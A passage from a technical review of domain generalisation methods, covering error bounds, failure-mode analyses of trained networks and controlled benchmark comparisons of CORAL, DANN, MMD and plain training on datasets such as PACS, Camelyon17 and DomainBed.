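The mixture assumption can also exclude domains that seem to lie between the training domains. Suppose every slide has dye strength 1 at one hospital and 3 at another. Any mixture of the two contains only slides of strength 1 or 3. A hospital where every slide has strength 2 is far from every such mixture, because a domain classifier could identify its slides by checking for strengths between 1.5 and 2.5. Similarly, digits rotated by 45° are not a mixture of digits rotated by 30° and 60°.

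Matching might still reduce $\gamma$, as measured on the features, by bringing the unseen domain's features closer to those of the training domains, but the theorem doesn't show that it does. Even if it does, two domains can have identical features and opposite labels, as in the folding example. A single labelling rule for all inputs makes $\ell$ zero for the inputs, but not necessarily for the features.

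A practitioner can measure the training errors and estimate $\varepsilon$, but not $\gamma$ or $\ell$. Unlabelled slides from the new hospital would allow an estimate of $\gamma$, but using them would turn the problem into domain adaptation. The best substitute for that estimate is to hold out each training hospital in turn and check how far it is from mixtures of the others. A large distance would be a warning, but a small one would be only modest evidence that the next hospital is also close.

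Recent work has the same limitation. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* (2026) still relies on the nearest mixture. The bound in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) includes the Wasserstein distance between the unseen domain and a mixture. This distance measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

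### When matching shrinks the covered region

Sicilia and colleagues extend this approach beyond mixtures. Let $\rho$ be the largest divergence $\Delta$ between two training domains, and let $\mathcal O$ be the set of all distributions within $\rho$ of every training domain. This set contains every mixture and usually much else. For any fixed weights $\varphi_i$ that sum to 1,

$$e_U(f)\;\le\;\sum_i\varphi_i\,e_i(f)+\min_{Q\in\mathcal O}\Delta(Q,U)+\rho+\sum_i\varphi_i\,e_i^*,$$

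where $e_i^*$ is the best joint error for the unseen domain and training domain $i$.

Their example has one training domain spread evenly from 0 to 2 and another from 2 to 4. A domain spread evenly from 1 to 3 isn't a mixture of the two, but it belongs to $\mathcal O$. But an interval separates the training domains perfectly, so $\rho$ has its maximum value of 1. Every distribution then belongs to $\mathcal O$, and the bound is at least 1. A larger $\mathcal O$ makes the second term smaller, but the larger $\rho$ it requires adds to the bound.

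As DANN makes the training domains more alike, $\rho$ falls and $\mathcal O$ shrinks with it, so an unseen domain that was inside $\mathcal O$ may end up outside. One term of the bound then improves, but another may get worse. The unseen domain may also stay inside, because the feature extractor changes its features too, and they may move in the same direction as the training domains' features.

To keep the training domains diverse, Sicilia and colleagues developed DANN with cooperative examples (DANNCE). It selects about half the training images and changes each in five small steps that make its domain easier for the domain classifier to recognise. A further loss keeps the label classifier's output close to what it was for the original image. DANN then trains on the altered and unaltered images together. The average accuracies on unseen domains, over three runs, were:

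| Dataset and network | Plain training | DANN | DANNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Office-Home, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

DANNCE improved on DANN by 0.2 to 0.9 points, but the results have no error bars, so this is weak evidence for the theory. The version of DANN tested also includes an entropy loss, so its lead over plain training may not come entirely from the domain classifier.

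Sicilia and colleagues assume that the best joint errors stay small after the feature extractor transforms the data. The two counterexamples violate this assumption, and checking it would require labels from the unseen domain.

### Drawing more domains

If domains are themselves random draws, training on more of them should help. *Representation via Representations* (Deng, Ding and colleagues, 2020) studies adversarial training in this setting, using $k$ draws from $N$ possible domains, with repeats allowed. Its adversarial penalty sums, over the $k$ draws, the probability that the domain classifier identifies the correct domain.

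They prove that as $k$ grows, the best domain classifier's score approaches a limit that depends only on the $N$ distinct domains. Repeats don't raise it, because the classifier can't tell two draws of the same hospital apart, so guessing one copy correctly more often means guessing the other correctly less often. The limit ranges from 1, when all $N$ feature distributions are identical, to $N$, when none overlap. For example, three hospitals with dark stain in 80%, 50% and 20% of patches score 1.6. With enough draws, the goal of adversarial training is therefore marginal invariance across all possible domains, but by then all of them have appeared in training and none is unseen.

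Their bound for finite $k$ shows that approaching this limit can take many draws. One of its terms disappears only when every possible domain has a probability of at least $k^{-1/4}$, which takes 10,000 draws with ten equally likely domains. Until then, the term equals the largest possible value of the adversarial penalty.

A separate theorem does cover unseen domains. It assumes that every possible domain lies within a divergence $\delta$ of some domain that has a probability of at least $p$. Leaving out terms for limited data, the error in any possible domain is then at most

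$$\frac{2}{p}\times(\text{average training error})+\delta.$$

The factor is needed because a domain with $p=0.1$ accounts for about a tenth of the draws, so an average error of 1% could hide an error of 10% in that domain. The extra factor of 2 allows for the domain turning up only half as often as expected. With $\delta=0.05$ and an average training error of 1%, the formula guarantees an error of at most 25%. With an average training error of 5%, it gives 105%.

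The theorem holds for every feature extractor and classifier, so it applies equally to plain training and gives no reason to prefer adversarial training. It also requires many domains. For 95% confidence with $p=0.1$, the printed formula requires 33 draws, but it has $k^2$ in an exponent where the standard inequality for independent draws (Hoeffding's) gives $k$. With that correction, the number is about 1,060. Someone with data from hundreds of hospitals could check how often one of them differs sharply from all the rest, but three hospitals are too few to estimate $p$ or $\delta$.

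The experiments give better evidence that more domains help than that the adversary does. On a version of Colored MNIST in which shape completely determines the label, adversarial training reached 86.1% accuracy with three training domains and 97.7% with six. On synthetic data, going from four to ten domains raised its accuracy from 90.6% to 95.6%, but a random forest, which ignores domain labels, gained more, rising from 79.4% to 89.0%. The synthetic tests used 5,000 examples per domain, so more domains also meant more data. Deng and colleagues report no results for their own network without the adversary.

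Other work studies when a finite number of training domains is enough. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) considers models that can output several labels at once. It finds that without restrictions on the possible domains, performance on the observed ones doesn't reliably carry over to new ones. With enough training domains, learning becomes possible if the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in every domain. A practitioner could test this condition on the training domains but not on an unseen one. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) characterises the required number using a quantity called the domain shattering dimension.

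### Reconstruction and small samples

Since discarded information can cause failures, one natural response is to make the features retain more of the input. Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off between Reconstruction Loss and Feature Alignment for Domain Generalization*, do this by adding a decoder to methods such as MMD and CORAL. In support, they prove a lower bound on the mutual information between features and labels in the unseen domain:

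$$I_U(Y;Z)\;\ge\;\max\big\{\,I_S(Y;Z)-W(K),\;\; I_U(Y;X)-Q(R)\,\big\}.$$

$K$ is the difference between the joint distributions of features and labels in the unseen domain and a training domain, and $R$ is the reconstruction loss in the unseen domain. $W(K)$ and $Q(R)$ are the most information that could be lost because of $K$ and $R$, respectively. All four depend on the unseen domain, but the method uses only training domains, so a practitioner can't compute them.

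High mutual information doesn't ensure accurate predictions either. In the example with two coordinates, $x_1$ determines the label in both domains, so its mutual information with the label is 1 bit in each, the maximum. But the relationship is reversed in the test domain, so the rule learned in training is wrong on every test input. A classifier can use the information a feature retains only if it can learn from the training data how that feature relates to the label.

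Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the smallest achievable $K$ never increases as the permitted reconstruction loss grows. They conclude that no method can minimise both $K$ and the reconstruction loss perfectly. This doesn't follow, because the smallest $K$ could be zero at every permitted loss, as it is when the domains are identical. The two goals can conflict only if the domains' inputs differ, as in the earlier example of two hospitals with different amounts of dye, where matching the features made perfect reconstruction impossible.

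Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies what a penalty on the classifier's complexity, without feature matching, can guarantee when data are scarce. For losses between 0 and 1, Zheng bounds the gap between test and training error by a sampling term plus $2\sqrt2$ times the average Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between training and test domains. A stronger complexity penalty reduces the sampling term, but Zheng acknowledges that nothing done in training can reduce the distance term.

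That second term is often large enough to make the bound useless. If a yes-or-no feature is present in 75% of one domain and 25% of another, the distance is 0.36 and the term is 1.02. The sampling term is also unreliable, because the proof multiplies the error by the number of examples without adjusting the rest of the inequality. For two training domains of 100 examples each and a classifier that is right half the time, the formula gives a chance of about one in nine million that the measured error rate is at least 10 percentage points too high, but the true chance is about 0.3%.

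## Where trained networks go wrong

Most of the quantities that theory leaves unmeasured can be measured only with labels from the unseen domain. Benchmark datasets have those labels, so researchers can use them after training to find out why a network failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split a network's error in a new domain into four parts, each with a different cause.

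### Splitting the error

They freeze the trained feature extractor and measure four error rates. The network's own last layer is linear, so they use only linear classifiers.

1. $E_0$ is the trained network's error in the training domains.
2. $E_1$ is the lowest error in the new domain that any linear classifier can reach on the frozen features. Estimating it means training a fresh classifier on the new domain's labels.
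3. $E_2$ is the new-domain error of a single classifier fitted to the training domains and the new domain together.
4. $E_3$ is the trained network's own error in the new domain, the usual test error.

The test error is then the sum of $E_0$ and the three increases from each rate to the next:

$$E_3 = E_0 + (E_1-E_0) + (E_2-E_1) + (E_3-E_2).$$

For example, a tumour network might have rates of 2%, 8%, 15% and 30%:

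| Part | Size in the example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| $E_0$ | 2 points | The network underfits the training hospitals |
| $E_1-E_0$ | 6 points | The features don't separate tumour from normal tissue at the new hospital |
| $E_2-E_1$ | 7 points | The features separate the classes, but no single classifier suits old and new hospitals |
| $E_3-E_2$ | 15 points | A good shared classifier exists, but training chose another |

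A better last layer on the same features would remove half of this network's error. The second and third parts of the error can shrink only if the features change. In the folding example from the previous section, a new classifier could label the test features perfectly, but no single classifier works in both domains, so the error counts toward the third part.

Galstyan and colleagues estimate $E_1$ and $E_2$ with logistic regression, which doesn't minimise the error rate directly and may miss the best classifier. A part can be negative, for instance if the new hospital's patches are easier than the training ones. They usually treat the validation domain as the new one to keep the test domain out of most of the analysis.

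They measure invariance in a similar way, as the accuracy of a newly trained linear domain classifier minus chance accuracy. They compute this for the training domains alone, for training and new domains together, and for training and new domains within each class. A linear domain classifier doesn't detect differences that the label classifier couldn't use either.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that good accuracy carries over to a new domain if the features are invariant within each class. Extra errors in a new domain therefore show up in the within-class measure. Suppose a network makes no mistakes at a training hospital but misses 20% of tumours at a new one. Its decision boundary can then be used to guess which hospital a tumour patch came from. If one guesses "new hospital" when the network answers "normal" and "training hospital" otherwise, the guess is right for every tumour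 patch from the training hospital and 20% of those from the new one. With equal numbers of patches from each, that is 60% accuracy, 10 points above chance.

### Invariance that stops at the training domains

The first experiment used a different Colored MNIST from the one described earlier. Galstyan and colleagues divided the digit images into five domains and used three for training. In each domain, every digit class had its own random colour, represented by a vector of 50 numbers. Colour therefore identified the digit perfectly within a domain, but a new domain had colours not seen in training.

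All the methods, including plain training, made the training domains nearly indistinguishable, but a domain classifier could still identify the new domain. Error on the new domain was usually above 0.8. The paper describes three colours per domain but plots ten digits; guessing would give an error of 0.67 with three digits and 0.9 with ten. Underfitting and poor class separation contributed almost nothing, so almost all of the error came from the last two parts.

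Memorised colours would explain this pattern. If the network learns which digit each training colour stands for, it can give all images of a digit the same features, whatever their domain. An unfamiliar colour then produces features in an arbitrary part of feature space. A new classifier trained on these features can still separate the digits, because each digit has a single colour in the new domain too, but nothing in training makes the old classifier fit them.

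The exception was a penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel measure of how strongly two variables $U$ and $V$ depend on each other. It is the squared MMD between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(U,V)=\|\mu_{UV}-\mu_U\otimes\mu_V\|^2.$$

Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, introduced the penalty to remove whatever the features reveal about the domain beyond what the label already reveals. In terms of mutual information, this is

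$$I(Z;D\mid Y)=I\big(D;(Z,Y)\big)-I(D;Y).$$

The data fix the last term, so training only has to weaken the dependence between the domain and the pair of features and label. The method adds $\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(D,(Z,Y))$ to the label loss, because HSIC is easier to estimate from a batch than mutual information. If the $C$ domains are equally common and the domain kernel is 1 for identical domains and 0 otherwise, this HSIC is $1/C$ times the variance from domain-invariant component analysis, computed on features and labels jointly. The penalty is therefore close to matching the joint distribution across domains with MMD.

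With $\lambda$ near 1, the features became invariant across all domains, including the new one, and the error fell to 0.09, the same as in training. At $\lambda=0.1$, the error stayed above 0.7. Stronger penalties made the features collapse, and the training error rose.

It isn't clear why HSIC succeeded where CORAL and DANN failed. Galstyan and colleagues did not test MMD, so the kernel, the use of labels or both could be responsible. The 2020 experiments suggest that the labels mainly speed up training. On a simpler dataset with only the digits 5, 6 and 9, HSIC without the label also exceeded 90% accuracy on unfamiliar colours, but took up to 30 passes through the data.

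The success also depends on when training stops. In the 2020 experiments, networks first learned the shapes and later went back to relying on colour. The network with the best accuracy on familiar colours scored 100% on those, 79.8% on new colours and 34.3% when the digits exchanged colours. The network selected for its accuracy on new colours scored about 96% on all three. Someone with data only from the training domains would have chosen the first network.

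### Worse class separation at the new hospital

On Camelyon17, by contrast, the invariance did extend to new data. For every method, the new hospital was about as hard to distinguish from the training hospitals as they were from one another. But this didn't lead to low error, and Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between the invariance measure and the error. Among the networks that performed well, the largest part of the error came from poor class separation at the new hospital, and this part varied widely between random seeds and between stages of training.

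In the first few passes through the training data, the hospitals were easy to tell apart and class separation at the new hospital was fairly stable. At this stage, the choice of classifier was the largest source of error there. Later, the hospitals became harder to tell apart, and class separation at the new hospital became erratic and often worse.

This also happened under plain training, with no domain penalty, so it isn't specific to the penalties. It also doesn't show that invariance destroys useful features, and Galstyan and colleagues say the causal link is unclear. Both changes could have a common cause. A network that already fits its training labels may gradually discard everything else, including the hospital's dye and details of tissue that would have helped at a new hospital. On PACS, by contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that feature variety held steady under plain training and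 dropped only when an adversary was added.

If training discards useful information, one remedy is not to train the features. Galstyan and colleagues took a network that others had pretrained on ordinary photographs with BYOL, a self-supervised method that needs no labels and teaches a network to match the features of two altered versions of the same image. They froze it and trained only a linear classifier on the tumour labels. The error rates were:

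| Training method | Features | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Trained from scratch | 0.164 | 0.287 |
| Plain | Frozen | 0.138 | 0.077 |
| Plain, no weight decay | Frozen | 0.097 | 0.070 |
| Spectral decoupling | Frozen | 0.111 | 0.070 |
| GroupDRO | Frozen | 0.140 | 0.078 |
| IRM | Frozen | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Shared classifier, fitted with the new hospital's labels | Frozen | 0.123 | 0.062 |

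Spectral decoupling penalises large outputs, and GroupDRO gives more weight to the domains with the highest loss. Neither beat plain training without weight decay. At the test hospital, plain training came within a percentage point of a classifier fitted with that hospital's own labels, so a better choice of classifier could hardly have reduced the error. At the validation hospital, plain training did better than the supposed lower bound of 0.123, so logistic regression had missed the best classifier. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in the frozen features, so invariance isn't necessary for low error.

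The drop from 0.287 to 0.070 is more than three times the standard deviation that Zhu and colleagues measured for plain training at this hospital, so it is too large to be chance. But the architecture and starting weights changed along with the freezing. The first network was a DenseNet-121 that started from random weights, and the second was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. Training every layer of the BYOL network would have shown how much of the gain came from freezing, but the paper doesn't report that run.

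### Classifiers that are equally good in training

The fourth part of the error arises because many classifiers fit the training domains about equally well and some of them fail elsewhere. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, turn this into a definition. A training domain $S$ is transferable to a new domain $T$ if every classifier that is nearly optimal in $S$ is also nearly optimal in $T$. Their measure of failure is

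$$\sup_{f\in\Gamma}\Big[\big(e_T(f)-e_T^*\big)-\big(e_S(f)-e_S^*\big)\Big],$$

where $\Gamma$ is the set of nearly optimal classifiers for $S$, and $e_S^*$ and $e_T^*$ are the lowest errors in that set.

By this definition, domains can look very different and still be transferable. In an example from the paper, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and negative inputs have label 1. In training, 10% of inputs are negative, compared with 90% in the new domain. A threshold at 0 classifies every input correctly in both domains, and a threshold at −0.01 has an error of 0.1% in training and 0.9% in the new domain. Marginal invariance would force the two error rates to sum to at least 80%, because the frequency of label 1 is 10% in training and 90% in the new domain.

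To test trained networks, Zhang, Yu and colleagues freeze the features and search near the learned last layer for a classifier that does well in one domain and badly in another. Gradient ascent widens the gap in loss between the two, keeping the weights within a distance $\delta$ of their original values. The table shows accuracy before and after this search, with unrotated digits ($\delta=2$) and art paintings ($\delta=0.2$) as the new domains. The training columns give accuracy on the training domain with the lowest loss.

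| Method | Rotated MNIST, new | Rotated MNIST, training | PACS, new | PACS, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 92.9% → 78.6% | 98.8% → 97.2% | 74.3% → 63.3% | 96.1% → 94.9% |
| DANN | 95.4% → 85.8% | 98.3% → 96.2% | not reported | not reported |
| CORAL | 95.9% → 91.8% | 99.3% → 98.9% | 83.1% → 80.7% | 97.3% → 97.6% |
| MMD | 96.2% → 93.6% | 99.1% → 99.0% | 81.4% → 65.0% | 97.3% → 93.1% |

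Another classifier near the plainly trained one for PACS loses only about one point in a training domain but 11 points on paintings. CORAL did well on both datasets. MMD did best on the digits but lost more than plain training on PACS, so matching feature distributions doesn't reliably produce transferable features. On Office-Home, CORAL lost 3.1 points, compared with 6.8 for plain training and 5.6 for MMD.

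Part of CORAL's advantage may come from its tendency to shrink the features, because a given change to the last layer's weights then has less effect on the output. The search used the same $\delta$ for every method on a dataset and didn't correct for feature scale. The search also can't prove transferability, only disprove it, because it may miss a bad classifier.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also train against this search, using only the training domains, and report results comparable to CORAL's. On two of the four datasets, they started from networks already trained with other methods.

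### Keeping domain-specific features

Perhaps the features should not be invariant. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of telling dogs from fish in sketches and photographs. Photographs of fish often show water and sketches don't, so an invariant model has to ignore the water, even though it would help classify new photographs.

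Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, calculate a lower bound on how much ignoring such information increases the label loss. They assume that the features and labels have the same joint distribution in every training domain. The features then carry the same amount of information about the label in every domain, and this can't exceed what the inputs provide in the least informative one. Suppose that patches at one hospital determine the label completely, providing 1 bit of information for two balanced classes, but poor staining at another leaves only 0.6 bits. Invariant features can carry at most 0.6 bits at either hospital, so the lowest possible label loss at the first rises by at least 0.4 bits.

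This theorem is about the training domains. A second theorem covers the unseen domain, but it compares the best classifiers that someone with full knowledge of that domain could choose. It doesn't show that a classifier learned from the training domains would use the additional information correctly.

The method of Bui and colleagues has two feature extractors. One trains against a domain classifier, as in DANN, and the other trains to help a domain classifier. A penalty on the covariance between their outputs discourages overlap, and the label classifier receives both. The method also sets aside each training domain in turn and adjusts the domain-specific extractor so that what it learns from the others also works there. Removing parts of the method gave these accuracies:

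| Features | Digits on coloured backgrounds | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant only | 65.7% | 83.7% |
| Domain-specific only | 70.7% | 83.4% |
| Both, without setting domains aside | 80.4% | 84.4% |
| Both, full method | 89.7% | 86.2% |

The digit dataset was built to produce the 24-point gain. Each class's background colour in the new domain resembled the one it had in a training domain, so the background was certain to help. PACS is a fairer test, and the full method beat invariant features there by 2.5 points. But plain training, which doesn't try to remove anything, scored 85.5%, so most of that gain only recovers the accuracy lost by making the features invariant.

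Later methods keep domain-specific information in other ways. Long and colleagues replace the last linear layer with a mixture of several normal distributions per class, so that tumour patches from different hospitals can form separate clusters. Their method scored 64.5% on Office-Home and 46.6% on DomainNet, against 60.5% and 43.7% for plain training. It also shuffles feature values that seem irrelevant to the class, so the mixture alone doesn't account for the gain.

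Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *What's in a Latent?*, group the training images by their features in a pretrained image generator and give the classifier a description of each image's group. This raised average accuracy on five datasets from 63.7% to 66.3%. The second figure is too favourable, because they chose the number of groups by test accuracy and took the better of two generators for each dataset. Their comparison of six pretrained networks as the source of the groups is more informative. On three of the four datasets compared, the network whose groups matched the real domains most closely also gave the highest accuracy. This suggests that information about the domain helped, although the networks differed in many other ways.

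All these methods depend on the link between domain-specific features and labels holding in the new domain. When Bui and colleagues put the digit 1 on a background that had appeared with the digit 2 in training, accuracy on 1s dropped by 40%. They argue that such reversals are unlikely in practice, since camels will usually stand in deserts and cows in fields. This argument is weaker for hospitals, where a link between dye and diagnosis may only reflect which patients each hospital sent.

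## Controlled comparisons with plain training

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduced a method, and the plain-training baselines in those papers vary widely. On PACS, plain training scored 65.3% in Li and colleagues' tests, 78.7% in Sicilia and colleagues' tests with ResNet-18, and 85.5% in Bui and colleagues' tests. These differences are many times larger than the gain from any penalty, so a two-point lead over a weak baseline may disappear once plain training uses the same network and receives the same amount of tuning.

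Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to make such comparisons fair. For the version of their study published in 2021, they trained 58,000 networks to compare 14 methods on seven datasets. This version replaces their 2020 preprint, which covered nine methods and 45,900 networks. The preprint's numbers still circulate, and some give a different impression of DANN and MMD.

### How DomainBed works

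For photographs and drawings, every method starts from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trains with the same random crops, flips and colour changes. For the two digit datasets, every method uses a smaller network and unaltered images. For each method and each unseen domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings, including the learning rate and the penalty weight, and trains a network with each. A selection rule then picks one of the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the procedure three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random search for settings. They report that more than 20 draws did not improve the results significantly.

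The selection rule needs care because a real user has no labelled data from the unseen domain. With three training hospitals and a fourth as the unseen one, DomainBed's three rules would work like this:

1. Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of the patches from each training hospital and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on two of the three hospitals and tests on the third, for each hospital in turn. It picks the settings with the best average and retrains on all three.
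3. Test-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled patches from the unseen hospital.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle and don't accept it as a valid way to benchmark methods. They apply it only to the final state of each network, which rules out early stopping, so its results aren't strictly an upper limit.

### Results by dataset

With training-domain validation, the accuracies on unseen domains were:

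| Dataset | Plain training | CORAL | MMD | DANN | Conditional DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.8% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 86.2% | 84.6% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 68.7% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 65.8% |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 45.8% |
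| DomainNet | 40.9% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| Average | 66.6% | 67.5% | 63.3% | 66.1% | 65.6% |

CORAL had the highest average of all 14 methods, 0.9 points above plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that no method's improvement was statistically significant, and advise practitioners to use plain training or CORAL.

The averages slightly understate the differences because all five methods do about equally well on both digit datasets. Over the other five datasets, CORAL leads plain training by 1.3 points and DANN trails it by 0.7. The choice of network matters much more, since moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised plain training's accuracy on the same five datasets from 58.0% to 63.3%, a gain about four times CORAL's lead.

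CORAL's strongest result is on Office-Home, where it beats plain training by 2.2 points, or about five standard errors. A lead of this size could easily occur by chance once in the 91 comparisons with plain training (13 methods on seven datasets), each with only three repetitions, though it would be convincing if it were the only comparison.

DANN's results are more uneven. It came close to CORAL on VLCS, where the results for each unseen domain in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) show that most of its gain came from VOC2007, with 77.2% against 74.6% for plain training. On PACS it did 1.7 points better than plain training on art paintings, but 3.4 points worse on cartoons and 5.8 points worse on sketches. One possible reason is that paintings, cartoons and photographs share colour and shading, which most sketches lack, so features that match across those three styles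 may not work on sketches. The sketch result also varied a lot between repetitions, with a standard error of 2.3 points.

On DomainNet, DANN scored 2.6 points below plain training, a gap that chance can't explain because both standard errors are 0.1. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports lower scores for DANN than for CORAL in all six DomainNet domains, with gaps ranging from 1.4 points on infographics to 6.1 on clip art. DomainNet has 345 classes, so a training batch contains only a fraction of them, and batches from two domains will differ in their classes even if the domains themselves match. A domain classifier can detect these differences. This can't fully explain DANN's lower score, though, because CORAL compares the same kind of batches and scored slightly above plain training.

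MMD's low average also comes mostly from DomainNet. Its mean there is 23.4% over three repetitions, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one repetition averaged 14% or less, and training or selection must have gone badly wrong in it. In the preprint, MMD scored 39.4% on DomainNet and averaged 66.8% overall, against 67.0% for plain training. In the final results, MMD is 0.9 points behind plain training when DomainNet is excluded. Saying that MMD is three points worse is therefore a poor summary of DomainBed's findings, although a method that can fail this badly is hard to recommend.

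With this selection rule, conditional DANN did no better than DANN, unlike in Li and colleagues' tests. It scored about a point lower on both VLCS and PACS, though the PACS difference is within the noise.

### Why Colored MNIST shows no effect

Plain training and CORAL, which have identical scores on Colored MNIST, both learned to rely on colour and failed almost completely when its usual link to the label was reversed. In Chen and colleagues' own DomainBed runs, plain training reached 72.2% and 72.9% when the unseen domain had the usual link, and 10.1% when the link was reversed. CORAL reached 71.7%, 73.2% and 10.2%.

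A penalty on the pooled features can't detect this shortcut, whereas conditional DANN in principle can. But even if one of the 20 conditional DANN networks had learned to use shape, training-domain validation would probably have rejected it, because colour predicts the label better than shape does when both training domains have the usual link between colour and label.

The methods do differ when models are selected using test labels. Plain training averages 57.8%, DANN 57.0%, CORAL 58.6%, conditional DANN 59.5% and MMD 63.3%. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) reaches 67.7%, still below the 75% available from shape alone. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also describes CORAL's failure on this dataset as more serious than its weaker results elsewhere.

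Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets with such a reversal, so DomainBed's averages mostly measure how well methods handle changes in appearance.

### How the selection rule changes the ranking

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out validation | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
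| MMD | 63.3% | 60.7% | 66.9% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| Conditional DANN | 65.6% | 62.2% | 68.2% |

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results table, CORAL beats plain training's average by 1.8 points with leave-one-domain-out validation, although their text makes the often-repeated claim that no method beat it by more than one point under any selection rule. Most of CORAL's lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where the standard errors are large, so it isn't strong evidence for CORAL.

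Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than training-domain validation for all five methods, even though it imitates the real task. About 60% of plain training's drop in accuracy comes from Colored MNIST, where accuracy fell from 51.5% to 36.7%. That dataset has only three domains, so with one unseen and another held out for validation, only one remains for training. A penalty on differences between domains then has nothing to compare, so the validation scores can't be used to choose the penalty weight.

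In the preprint, DANN scored 61.2% with this rule, compared with 63.8% for plain training, which made it look unusually dependent on good tuning. Nearly four fifths of that gap came from the two digit datasets, where DANN's standard errors were 7.7 and 5.5 points. In the final version, DANN scored 63.4% and plain training 63.2%. This lead is no more reliable than the earlier deficit, because DANN would again be slightly behind without Colored MNIST.

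### Reruns from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers trained CORAL and plain training again as baselines for new methods. Chen and colleagues did so on VLCS. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) sets its own runs beside the published figures and got lower accuracy for both methods. On PACS, for instance, plain training reached 84.1% instead of 85.5%, and CORAL 82.9% instead of 86.2%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares the two methods on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, among other datasets. The table gives CORAL's accuracy minus that of plain training, in percentage points:

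| Dataset | DomainBed, 2021 | Chen and colleagues | *Common Principal Component Networks* | *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | +1.3 | −0.8 | +1.1 | |
| PACS | +0.7 | | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Office-Home | +2.2 | | | −0.6 |
| Terra Incognita | +1.5 | | | −3.4 |

CORAL scored lower than plain training in five of these six newer comparisons, including Office-Home, where its original lead had looked most reliable. Most of these differences are small compared with the stated errors. The exception is Terra Incognita, where plain training scored 47.2% and CORAL 43.8%. In the same source, MMD scored lower than both, with 81.4% on PACS, 60.1% on Office-Home and 42.2% on Terra Incognita.

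These authors had no particular reason to tune CORAL well, since it was competing with their own methods, but the same was true of plain training. CORAL's first place in DomainBed was probably partly luck.

### Hospitals and other natural shifts

Koh and colleagues designed WILDS to test methods on shifts that occur in practice. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the main lesson of WILDS is that large losses remain on its ten real-world datasets even for methods that do very well on synthetic tasks. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, DANN did worse than plain training on two of these datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam, although the Camelyon17 difference is only about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

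*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found similar results on medical data. One test used chest X-rays, with the PadChest collection as the unseen domain. Models trained on other data did significantly worse on PadChest than models trained on it, so the methods had room to improve performance. None of the methods consistently beat plain training, and many did significantly worse. CORAL did quite well when the task had only two classes.

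A second test used eICU, a collection of intensive-care records, with the South as the unseen region. Plain training did as well as models that had access to data from the South, which suggests that the region wasn't very different from the others. In this situation, increasing the penalty weight could significantly reduce accuracy. A hospital that adds a domain penalty as a precaution may therefore lose accuracy if the new site is similar to the training sites, and it can't know beforehand whether the site will be similar.

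### Motion sensors and Wi-Fi signals

The largest recent comparisons test models that recognise activities such as walking or climbing stairs from motion-sensor data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments with four network architectures and 13 training objectives. The unseen domain was a new dataset in one set of tests and a new position of the phone on the body in the other.

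The domains were very different. From simple frequency features, logistic regression could tell two datasets apart with about 91% accuracy on average, and two body positions with about 96%. These large differences were not enough to make alignment useful here. When Napoli and Borin chose the settings on the training domains, no objective significantly beat plain training in either set of tests, and several were significantly worse on new datasets.

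They also counted how often each objective beat plain training across the grid of settings, good and bad. On new datasets, CORAL beat plain training in 32.9% of runs and scored 2.0 points lower on average. On new positions, it beat plain training in 52.1% of runs and matched it on average. These figures measure the risk of using CORAL without careful tuning, not how well it can perform. The best objective by this count was ERM++, an improved form of plain training that, among other things, averages the network's weights during training. It beat plain training in 52.9% of all runs, with an average difference of zero.

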